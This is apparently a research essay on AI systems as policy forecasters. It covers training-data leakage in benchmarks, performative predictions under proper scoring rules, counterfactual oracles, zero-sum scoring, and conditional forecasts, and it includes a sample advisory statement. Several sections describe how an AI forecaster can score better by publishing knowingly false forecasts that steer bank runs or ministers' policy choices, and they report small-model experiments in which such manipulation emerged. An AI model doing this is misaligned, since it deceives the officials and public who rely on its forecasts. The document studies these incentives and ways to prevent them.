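A language model may have learned the effects of past policies from its training data, a problem researchers call leakage. If it has, the obvious way to test an AI advisor, asking it about policies whose effects are known, measures its memory instead of its ability to predict.

In Policy-Cast, a simple rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86 on 99 bills that had either passed or failed. A language model given the text of each bill scored 0.80. A system of several AI agents scored 0.96, one of the paper's best results, but developers had trained its models after 64% of the bills were decided, so the training data may have included those outcomes. Le and colleagues therefore don't treat the scores as a fully controlled test of forecasting.

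Memorization can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 64 out of 100 bills and predicts 75% of the other 36 correctly. It will score 64 + 27 = 91%, although its accuracy on a new bill is only 75%.

The information that researchers give a model can also reveal the outcome. In one Policy-Cast example, the model had to predict whether a US research program would benefit the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the description already included NVIDIA's $30 million commitment to it. Le and colleagues mention this, and they also found 229 supposedly earlier events whose sources were analyses published after the date of the bill.

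Leakage is especially hard to avoid in tests of policy effects, because well-studied policies attract so much commentary. A current chatbot asked about Britain's probation reform might explain persuasively why the payments would fail, because auditors, inspectors and Gilbert have already explained why they did. Researchers could test an older model trained before the reform, but they would learn little about current models. Forecasting tournaments avoid leakage by using questions about events that have not happened yet, but for a policy like the probation reform, researchers would have to wait at least two years for the first results.

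### Reasoning about incentives or repeating patterns?

Lucas's critique applies to a fixed equation that treats every tax change alike. A language model can use details of the change, such as whether a tax credit is temporary, to work out how firms would respond. The football fan in Sargent's example reasons the same way about a game with three downs.

Language models also learn from records of many countries and centuries, including wars, new currencies and failed price controls. Economists often have data from only one policy regime, whereas a model with evidence from hundreds has some basis for guessing which patterns would hold after a policy change. The results from DSGE-Gym partly support this argument, since the same networks did far better when their training data covered a variety of policies. An AI advisor could also write an economic model for the question, solve it under the new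 rule, and compare the answer with those of rival models, all much faster than economists do.

When a model explains a policy's effects correctly, it can be hard to tell whether it worked out the answer or repeated a familiar one. A model trained on economics textbooks will say that firms buy more equipment under a temporary tax credit, because Lucas said so in 1976 and lecturers have repeated it ever since. That answer doesn't show that the model could work out how people would respond to a tax that no textbook covers. There are also many past policies to learn from, but few examples of any particular one, and the effects of each are hard to separate from everything else that was happening at the time.

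Good reasoning also isn't enough without the right facts. The economists who built the Czech model understood incentives well, but they also needed to know that companies could borrow in euros, how much cheaper it was, and how many would do it. An AI advisor with access to recent loan data might have noticed the change sooner, but only if it had checked the data. Similarly, an AI can't establish by argument alone that a parameter is structural.

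The claim that AI can escape Lucas's critique is plausible but unproven, and so is the claim that AI only repeats old patterns. A government can reasonably use an AI advisor to list the ways people might respond to a policy, but it has much less reason to trust the advisor's estimate of how many will respond in each way.

### What would settle it

The two views imply different forecasts for policies that look alike in past data but give people different reasons to act. Suppose researchers invent a tax with an unfamiliar loophole, and describe two versions that differ only in whether people can use it. A system that repeats patterns should give about the same forecast for both, while one that reasons about incentives should predict a difference that matches what people then do. The researchers could test this by paying volunteers to make decisions under each version in a laboratory. The results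 could not have leaked into the training data, because the tax had never existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying something similar with Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and replay from the same point many times, so they can observe the causal effect that a forecaster was supposed to predict. As Alexander says, forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world, but researchers could still use it to measure how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Changing one move only tests whether an AI can predict the effect of an unexpected change, so to test Lucas's point, the researchers would also have to change the game's rules and tell the players.

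The final test would have to use real policies, since volunteers playing for small sums in games and laboratories may behave differently from firms with millions at stake. Before each policy began, researchers would record an AI system's prediction of how much people's behavior would change. They would then measure the actual change by comparing places that adopted the policy with similar places that did not, ideally with a lottery deciding which places adopted it. They would compare the AI's accuracy with that of expert economists and of a statistical model fitted to the old data. If the AI beat the statistical model only on policies that resembled earlier ones, that would support the view that it repeats patterns.

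Such a test would need many policies. Someone who guessed at random whether each policy would raise or lower some outcome would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so even a 70% success rate would be only modest evidence of skill. With 30 policies, the chance of doing that well by luck falls to about 2%. Local governments change parking charges, benefit rules and school schedules often enough to provide that many cases within a few years. National governments rarely replace a currency or a tax system, and the old data help least with changes like these.

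## Does rewarding an AI for accuracy make its forecasts honest?

Developers often train AI forecasters by rewarding them for accuracy. If a forecast can't affect the event it predicts, the forecaster's best strategy under the right kind of reward is to report the true chance. If the forecast can affect the event, the forecaster may score better by publishing a number it knows to be false.

### Scores that reward the truth

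A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. The best-known rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score measures loss, so lower is better.

Suppose the chance of a recession next year is 30%. A forecaster who reports 30% has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while one who reports 20% has an expected loss of 0.22. In general, if the true chance is q,

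expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the report is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't change q can reduce only the first term, and reporting p = q reduces it to zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if reporting the true chance always gives a better expected score than any other report. Some natural-looking rules aren't strictly proper. If the loss were the distance between p and y, for example, the forecaster would do best to report that a recession was impossible.

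Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use it to train language models to predict text.

These results depend on q staying the same whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken and colleagues found this assumption stated in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, but most later work leaves it unstated.

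### How a false forecast can score better

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance of a run on a bank, and a higher forecast frightens more depositors. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.4p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance of a run, is 1/3, because p = 0.2 + 0.4p only when p = 1/3.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
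|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The system gets the best expected score by reporting 0, even if it knows that the chance of a run will then be 20%. The false report loses 0.040 through inaccuracy but gains 0.062 by making the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second effect steering.

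At this bank, the false report happens to calm depositors. At a weaker bank, the chance of a run might be 0.4 + 0.4p. The fixed point is then 2/3, but the system scores best by reporting that a run is certain, which raises the chance to 0.8.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast that isn't a fixed point sometimes scores best, even when exactly one fixed point exists. They also prove that if the response function, which maps forecasts to outcome probabilities, is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

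At the first bank, reporting 30% instead of 1/3 makes the chance of a run 32%. This adds only 0.0004 in inaccuracy but reduces unpredictability by 0.0046. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a misreport grows with the square of its size, while the gain grows in direct proportion to its size. Some small misreport therefore improves the expected score, unless the event already has a 50% chance or small changes in the forecast don't affect its probability.

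The strength of the forecast's influence limits how false the best-scoring report can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most

s × |p − 0.5|,

where s is the largest change in the actual chance per unit of change in the forecast. At the first bank, s is 0.4, so a report of 0 could be wrong by at most 20 percentage points, and it is wrong by exactly that much. If s were only 0.05, the error could never exceed 2.5 points. The problem is therefore small for forecasts that few people act on.

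Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, about the same as if a forecast were 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. They generated people's responses at random, so this doesn't show how large the errors would be in practice.

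When there are several fixed points (forecasts that are correct once people react to them), accuracy alone may not decide between them. In one example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would all be correct. The expected Brier loss, where lower is better, is 0.24 at 60% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the forecaster scores equally well whether its forecast leads to a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

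### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. Their rules make the penalty for a misreport grow exponentially with the probability. One such rule would lead the forecaster at the first bank to report 35% when the chance of a run was 34%. But it would penalize a small error near 67% almost 800 times as heavily as the same error near 50%.

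Any rule with such a guarantee provably has this kind of imbalance, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI system trained with such a rule might become very accurate at some probabilities and inaccurate at others. If there are three or more possible outcomes, as in a forecast of whether the economy will shrink, stagnate or grow, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

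Another option is to punish forecasters who misreport. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the gap between the report and the true chance. If the auditor knows that the honest report for the first bank is 1/3, and the expected penalty is the square of the gap, the forecaster's best report rises from 0 to 27.8%. A penalty ten times as large raises it to 32.7%. In Chan's model, if the scoring rule is strictly proper, no finite penalty makes the honest report the best one unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

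The direction of the misreport depends on how people react. Chan also considers cases where an extreme forecast makes the event less certain, such as when a front-runner's supporters stay home because victory seems assured. The forecaster then gains by reporting a number too close to 50%.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit alone, so that the forecaster earns nothing by influencing the event. This resembles a salary with penalties for misconduct, and it could work for a human expert whose emails and working papers an auditor can inspect. Chan acknowledges that it is less clear how this would work for an AI system. The auditor would also need to know roughly what the honest forecast was, and a government that knew this would have less need for the forecaster.

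### Forecasts for several policies

A minister usually wants to know what would happen under each available policy, but only the chosen policy's forecast can be compared with an outcome. This gives an AI rewarded for accuracy another way to gain from a false report.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. Suppose one job-training program has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and a minister will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If an AI advisor reports both chances honestly, the minister chooses the better program and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the advisor instead reports 20% for the better program and 25% for the other, the minister chooses the worse program and the expected loss is only 0.19. Because nobody runs the better program, the false 20% forecast is never exposed, and the advisor's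 record looks excellent because its forecast for the chosen program was correct.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts if a minister always picks the policy with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee correct forecasts, even for the policy that the government adopts, if the person who sets the reward doesn't know how forecasts lead to decisions.

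The proof uses a decision process that responds to honest forecasts by choosing the policy whose results are harder to predict. A government might do this without meaning to. Suppose it will adopt a new rule on drug prices only if the forecast chance of a shortage is below 8%. The true chance is 10% under the new rule and 50% under the current one. If the advisor is honest, the government keeps the current rule and the advisor's expected squared-error loss is 0.25. If the advisor reports 7% for the new rule, the government adopts it and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Because the new rule is then in force, the false forecast can be checked against what happens, but it would take many such decisions to distinguish 7% from 10%.

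### Ways around the impossibility

In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker choose at random, giving every policy some chance, and divide the advisor's loss on the chosen policy by the probability of choosing it. If the minister picks the program with the better forecast 90% of the time, the loss is divided by 0.9 when that program is chosen and by 0.1 when the other is. On average, the advisor's loss then equals the sum of its losses on both programs, whichever one its forecasts favor. That sum is 0.44 if the advisor is honest and 0.53 if it reports 20% for the better program.

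This requires the minister to choose the worse program one time in ten. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people can't credibly promise to take a sufficiently bad action, even with a small probability. A tiny probability doesn't help much, because training an AI this way would then take an enormous amount of data.

Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One combines a reward for good results with a smaller reward for accuracy. If the advisor earns 1 point when the chosen program succeeds, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), its expected score is 0.65 for reporting honestly and 0.41 for steering the minister to the worse program. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than the difference between the programs' expected results, so that the advisor never gains by sacrificing results for predictability.

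This works only if the government can express what it wants as a formula and is willing to give the advisor a stake in the outcome. That may be easy for a job program. But for a reform that affects growth, inequality and public health, officials may disagree about the formula, and an advisor would have a reason to exploit anything the formula left out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the related objection that rewarding predictions for leading to desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent, which people who want a pure predictor hope to avoid.

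The other solution removes the reward for predictability. The expected Brier loss is inaccuracy plus unpredictability, and a government that sees enough similar cases can estimate the second part and subtract it. Suppose the advisor reports a 0% chance of a run at each of 100 similar banks, and 20 of them have one. Boeken and colleagues' formula gives

(0.2 − 0)² − (0.2 × 0.8)/99 = 0.038.

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the number of runs. On average, the result equals the squared gap between the forecast and the actual chance of a run, so an honest forecaster expects a loss of zero and can't do better by influencing depositors. The method works even if the decision process is unknown, as long as a correct forecast exists. But it requires at least two comparable cases for every policy, and more for a reliable estimate in any single evaluation. It is therefore of little use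 for forecasts about a whole national economy.

Hudson proposes having two or more AI advisors compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so their rewards always add up to zero. If one advisor steers the minister toward a more predictable program, the program is easier for all of them to forecast, so none gains an advantage.

Suppose the minister goes by the more optimistic forecast for each program. If both advisors report 20% for the better program, the minister chooses the worse one and both advisors score zero. If one advisor instead reports the true 50%, the minister chooses the better program. The honest advisor's expected Brier loss is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest advisor scores the difference, 0.09. Hudson proves that in any stable outcome the minister can identify the best policy and gets an honest forecast for it. Forecasts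 for the rejected policies may still be somewhat false unless the minister sometimes chooses at random among acceptable policies.

Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that all advisors know the true probabilities. In practice, two advisors may share a mistaken belief, and competition between them doesn't correct it.

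### Oracles that nobody reads

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems, called oracles, that only answer questions, because systems that pursue goals in the world seem more dangerous. But an oracle can influence the world through its answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a system that sought accuracy above all might steer people toward highly predictable futures, and that these are not generally good.

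Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle makes a forecast.
2. With some small probability, a machine hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, people read the forecast and the oracle gets no reward.

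An oracle that maximizes only this reward gains nothing by influencing its readers. It scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its forecasts were still wrong when people read them. For example, a company that would have earned 6 on its own earned 7.8 after the network forecast 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

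Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it describes a world its readers are no longer in. This is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn, but it matters less to a health ministry that wants to know how bad an epidemic would be without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

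The design also has practical drawbacks. If the machine hides one answer in 100, the oracle gets feedback on only 1% of its forecasts, and the ministry must sometimes face an epidemic without advice. The ministry can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. How well this version works depends on how well the model represents a world without the answer.

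More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposed preventing the problem through training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never adjust it based on the effects of its published predictions. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes. The paper also gives requirements, but no finished method, for the crucial step of separating facts about the world from people's claims about it.

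Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome may find that any one of several forecasts would come true if issued. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier work on the same program, acknowledges that the predictor would then be free to choose among these self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Does ordinary training create the incentive?

A proof about which report scores best doesn't show that a trained AI system will learn to give that report. Training on past events can't teach a system that its forecasts influence outcomes, because the events have already happened. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, such training neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking its own influence into account. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalizes, which is hard to predict.

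Developers already use the Brier score as the reward when training language models to forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, and *AlphaBet* (2026) does it with questions whose answers are already known. But Xu et al. warn of leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), since the model may already have access to the answers. Questions about future events avoid this, but the model's forecasts might then influence the answers.

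*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on such live questions, but its training method doesn't directly reward steering. The method draws several forecasts for each question, scores them all against the same outcome, and reinforces the ones that score better than the others. A forecast therefore can't beat the rest by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several training methods that also hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast lead to fixed points. This is reassuring about honesty, but it doesn't ensure that the fixed point is good for the public.

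Hudson lists several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or people might select among finished models by their track records. Suppose a bank regulator tries a different AI advisor in each region and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. If every region's banks respond like the first bank above, an honest advisor has an expected loss of 0.222, compared with 0.200 for one that always reports 0. With enough forecasts, the regulator will probably keep the dishonest advisor, even if its developers never intended it to influence anyone.

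Experiments with small models support the concern about selection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had models predict two random quantities that averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if a model predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, but they often did when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

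In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection improved a recommender's accuracy sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. In the simpler tests, moving models between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem, because a model no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. This method didn't work well in the news simulation.

Selection isn't always necessary. In another test, researchers set a model to value only immediate reward, but gave it the option of giving up some of that reward to improve its position at the next step. When trained with a standard method called Q-learning, the model still learned to make this trade in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its actions, so the method credited the current action with a reward that had resulted from the previous one.

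Hudson tested a case in which training directly rewards steering. Small networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and the training took into account how each forecast would change the decision. The networks became better at predicting the results of the chosen action but worse across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the networks' accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

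These experiments show that some kinds of training can produce manipulative forecasts, but they all used small models in artificial settings. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a large language model trained to forecast. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could invent thousands of banks where the chance of a run was 0.2 + 0.4p, with p being the forecast probability, then simulate the outcomes and reward a language model with the Brier score. The model would have learned to be honest in that setting if its forecasts settled near 33%, or to mislead depositors for a better score if they fell toward 0.

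## How should an AI advisor state a forecast that its advice could change?

Sometimes no forecast an AI advisor could publish would be correct, even if the advisor is perfectly honest. In Boeken and colleagues' simplest version of the epidemic case, the ministry orders distancing if the published chance of a surge is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

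The advisor can escape by publishing two numbers:

- Chance of a surge without distancing: 100%.
- Chance of a surge with distancing: 0%.

The ministry compares the two forecasts and orders distancing. No surge comes, as the second forecast predicted. The first forecast was also correct, because a surge would have come if the ministry had done nothing. The ministry's decision determines which forecast applies, but it can't make either one false.

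### When a conditional forecast has a correct answer

Boeken and colleagues prove a theorem about when this works, using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. In the simple epidemic, the arrows run from the forecast to distancing and from distancing to infections. The pair of forecasts is conditional on distancing, which lies on the only path from the forecast to infections. If the conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome, there is always a correct conditional forecast that stays correct when published. If any path stays open, knowing the diagram isn't enough to be sure that a correct forecast exists, because for any open path the proof constructs a case in which reactions along it make every possible forecast wrong.

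A conditional forecast can still change the outcome it predicts if people react to the published numbers. Suppose there would be 10,000 infections a week without distancing, but parents keep their children home from school whenever the published figure for "no distancing" is above 5,000, which cuts infections to 4,000. If the advisor publishes 10,000, parents keep their children home and there are 4,000 infections. If it publishes 4,000, parents send their children to school and there are 10,000. The forecast for "no distancing" therefore has the same problem as the original single number.

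The theorem is about guarantees, so a correct forecast can still exist when a path is open, for instance if people's caution grows smoothly with the published figure. But to find that forecast, the advisor would have to know how strongly people react to the figure, which it wouldn't need to know if the path were blocked.

Conditioning on an action can also fail if the ministry acts on information that the advisor lacks. Suppose half of all outbreaks are mild and half are severe, and with distancing they cause 1,000 and 3,000 infections a week. The ministry can tell which kind it faces from private hospital reports. After an alarming forecast it always orders distancing, so infections under distancing average 2,000. After a reassuring forecast it orders distancing only if the outbreak is severe, so infections under distancing average 3,000. The average therefore depends on the forecast, even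 though nobody else reads it. The advisor can avoid this by giving separate forecasts for good and bad hospital reports, or by forecasting what would happen if the ministry ordered distancing regardless of the reports.

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be hard to justify in practice. The obvious fix is to condition the forecast on more variables. In the school example, the advisor could give four forecasts, one for each combination of whether there is distancing and whether children are at home or at school.

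### Rules and beliefs

For most economic policies, a forecast can still affect the outcome by changing what people believe about the future. In Lucas's example, a temporary tax credit had several times the effect of a permanent one of the same size. An advisor asked what a 10% credit would do therefore needs to give separate forecasts for a temporary credit and a permanent one. It also has to distinguish the policy from what people believe about it. A government may intend a credit to be permanent, but if firms expect the next government to repeal it, they will hurry to buy equipment as if it were temporary.

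The Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* describes a similar difficulty with interest rates. Economists usually estimate how quickly rate changes affect inflation by studying surprise changes, many of which fade or reverse within a few quarters. Banks may not fully pass such brief changes on to mortgages with rates fixed for two or five years. A lasting change in how the central bank responds to inflation may therefore take longer to work than these studies suggest. An advisor that used them to predict the effect of a new policy rule would be estimating the effect of a single rate change instead.

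The advisor should treat rules and beliefs differently, because the government chooses the rule but can't choose what people believe. The advisor doesn't need to predict which rule the government will choose, and its advice could change that prediction anyway. But it needs to estimate how many people will hold each belief under each rule, using surveys or the government's record of keeping similar promises. Otherwise the minister gets a list of possibilities without knowing which to expect.

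### What forecasters do now

Climate scientists have the easiest version of this problem. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts average global temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution. Governments, firms and households may react to the predictions, but almost everything they can do about the temperature works by changing air pollution. Their reactions can therefore affect which scenario occurs, but hardly affect the temperature under any given scenario. Reflecting sunlight into space to cool the planet would be an exception and would need its own scenarios.

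However, a minister can't choose a level of pollution directly. To learn how a carbon tax would affect the temperature, the minister also needs a forecast of how much people would pollute under the tax, and that forecast has all the difficulties of economic prediction. A forecast is more reliable when it assumes something closer to the outcome, such as a level of pollution instead of a tax, but it then leaves more of the minister's question unanswered.

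Central banks base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates. The Bank of England had just raised its rate to 4% when it published its November 2026 projections. For those projections, it assumed the rate would follow the path financial markets expected, which reached 4.9% at the end of 2027. On that path, the bank's central projection showed inflation falling from 4% at the end of 2027 to 1.8% two years later, slightly below its 2% target.

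The bank also published two scenarios with the same interest rates. In one, oil costs about 30% more than in the central projection and gas a little over 50% more, and firms and workers respond by raising prices and wages further. In the other, demand is so weak that firms and workers don't respond to higher energy prices. Holding interest rates fixed makes the scenarios easy to compare. But in the first scenario inflation stays above target, and the bank would presumably raise rates further to prevent that. Like a forecast of infections without distancing, this scenario is a useful warning but is unlikely to come true.

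The Bank of England partly deals with this by calculating how several policy rules would set interest rates in each scenario. Under these rules, rates would be materially higher in the scenario with expensive energy, and eventually lower if demand is weak. This comes closer to what Lucas asked for, but the Bank doesn't promise to follow any of the rules, so the public can't plan around them with confidence.

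The bank's own actions could also affect two of the assumptions behind its projections. The bank took the expected interest rates from market prices in the 15 working days to October 27, before it published the projections. Traders who read that inflation would fall below target might conclude that rates would not need to rise so far. The forecast would then be based on expectations they no longer held. The bank also warns that waiting for firms and workers to start raising prices and wages may make large increases more likely. How strongly they respond therefore depends partly on policy, although the scenarios treat it as a separate assumption.

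The Bank of England has switched between publishing a central projection and publishing several scenarios. In February, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented a central projection as a reasonable baseline if neither of the main risks materialized. In April, it published three scenarios instead because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). By November, it had a central projection again. A central projection shows readers which outcome to plan for first, but it also encourages them to ignore the others.

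Epidemiologists can sometimes avoid making a forecast conditional on policy by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland by Bracher and colleagues, who chose horizons short enough that new public health measures would hardly affect the figures. Many of the people who will enter hospital next week have already caught the virus, so a single forecast can be correct whatever the health ministry does. Such a forecast helps a hospital decide how many nurses to call in, but it comes too late for the ministry to prevent a surge.

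The British government's scenarios for AI go furthest in leaving policy out. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, which differ in such things as how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how many jobs it displaces. None includes any action by the British government. The earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, "explicitly avoided" such actions so that officials could test new policies against the scenarios. In the scenario "Transformation Economy", for instance, AI does most tasks without human involvement, many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. A department can ask how well a retraining program would work in that world.

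This is a sensible way to test a policy, but the scenarios are only part of a conditional forecast. The department still has to estimate what its program would do in each future. A future in which Britain does nothing also differs from one in which nobody expects it to act. Firms that expect a tax on automation may delay replacing staff, or rush to do it before the tax is due to start, even if the tax never comes.

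The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the five scenarios and stresses that they are not predictions. It says the real future will contain elements of all five. That makes the scenarios almost impossible to prove wrong. An AI advisor could use them as conditions, but it should add forecasts specific enough to check.

### A sample statement

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under human direction, argues that officials underuse forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. The paper recommends building forecasts around conditional questions and naming observable events that should make officials reconsider. One example is AI systems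 automating more than half of AI research, which would undermine plans based on slow progress.

The following statement applies these ideas to a simpler policy, using invented numbers. A government is considering a £3,000 grant, starting in January, for households that install a heat pump. It hasn't decided whether the grant should be permanent or last for one year.

**Sample advisory statement (invented numbers)**

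Over the next two years, households would install about 120,000 heat pumps with no grant, 138,000 with a one-year grant and 160,000 with a permanent grant. The permanent grant would lead to 22,000 more installations than the one-year grant, with a likely range of 5,000 to 40,000.

The table gives installations in thousands for each rule and belief. Each range should contain the actual number about eight times in ten.

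| Policy rule | What households expect | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | No grant | 60 (55–65) | 60 (50–70) |
| No grant | A grant in year 2 | 50 (40–60) | 70 (55–85) |
| Permanent grant | It will last | 80 (70–95) | 80 (65–100) |
| Permanent grant | It will end after a year | 105 (85–120) | 55 (35–80) |
| One-year grant | It will end after a year | 105 (85–120) | 35 (20–50) |
| One-year grant | The government will extend it | 80 (70–95) | 50 (35–65) |

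- Likely beliefs: With no grant, few households will expect one. If the grant is permanent, about 70% of households will expect it to last and 30% will expect it to end after a year. If it is for one year, 80% will expect it to end on time and 20% will expect an extension.
- Effect of publication: If the ministry publishes this statement in October, about 4,000 households (2,000 to 8,000) will postpone an installation from this year to next. The table leaves them out. News coverage may also convince more people that the grant will end. For every extra 10% of households who believe this, first-year installations will rise by about 2,500.
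- Relationships assumed stable: Households respond to a lower price as they did under earlier, smaller grants. Installers raise their prices by no more than £600 and can fit up to 120,000 heat pumps a year.
- Signs that the forecast has failed: The average price rises by more than £600 in the first three months, waiting times pass 12 weeks, or the share of households who expect the grant to end differs from the estimate by more than 15 percentage points. If any of these happens, the ministry should ask for a new forecast.

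The two grants are identical during the first year, but the forecast for that year can be 80,000 or 105,000, depending only on what households expect. Those who think the grant will end bring forward installations they had planned for the second year. An advisor that conditioned only on whether there was a grant could not explain this difference. The forecast for no grant also depends on beliefs, because people who expect a grant will wait for it.

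Each total at the top is an average of the rows, weighted by the share of households likely to hold each belief. For the permanent grant, the first-year total is 0.7 × 80,000 + 0.3 × 105,000 = 87,500 installations, and the same calculation gives 72,500 for the second year. The forecast for the one-year grant is 100,000 installations in the first year and 38,000 in the second.

The statement could still change the outcome it predicts, since households may react to its publication. It therefore includes separate estimates of those reactions, which are probably its least reliable part. A ministry that kept the statement private could ignore these estimates at first, but households would react similarly once it announced the grant.

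### Ranges

Forecasters often base their ranges on past errors. The Bank of England does this in its fan charts, which show the spread of possible outcomes around the central projection. It warns that the charts don't reflect whether current risks point mainly up or down. A more basic problem with a new policy is that the past errors occurred without it. If forecasts of heat pump installations were usually within 5,000 of the actual number when there was no grant, we still know little about how far off they will be when there is one. This is why the sample ranges are wider for the grants.

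Giving a range is also more honest than giving an average when studies disagree. The Bank of England collected estimates of how long a change in interest rates takes to have its greatest effect on inflation, and they ranged from about nine months to four years. A government with an election in two years needs to know that range, because voters could feel the greatest effect either before or after they vote.

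Ranges for separate policies can make a comparison look more uncertain than it is. If gas turns out cheaper than expected, fewer households will want heat pumps under any policy. If this reduced installations by 15,000 over two years with either grant, the totals would fall to 145,000 and 123,000, but the permanent grant would still lead to 22,000 more. Uncertainty about gas prices would then widen the range for each total without affecting the difference. An advisor should therefore give a range for the difference as well, as the sample statement does.

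### Costs

A full conditional forecast is long. The sample has six rows, four of them for grants of a single size. With three sizes of grant and three possible gas prices, those four rows would become 36. An AI advisor could produce them in seconds, but a minister would not read them. The advisor could show only the rows that might change the decision and give the others on request.

More rows can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. Each row covers a narrower situation, so the advisor has fewer past cases to base it on. For example, earlier grants might provide good evidence about households that expected a grant to end on time, but none about households that wrongly expected a permanent grant to end. The advisor would have to estimate the row for the second group from assumptions about how people plan. If it rounds both rows to the nearest 5,000, they look equally reliable.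 It should mark which figures come from observed behavior and which from reasoning, especially since AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

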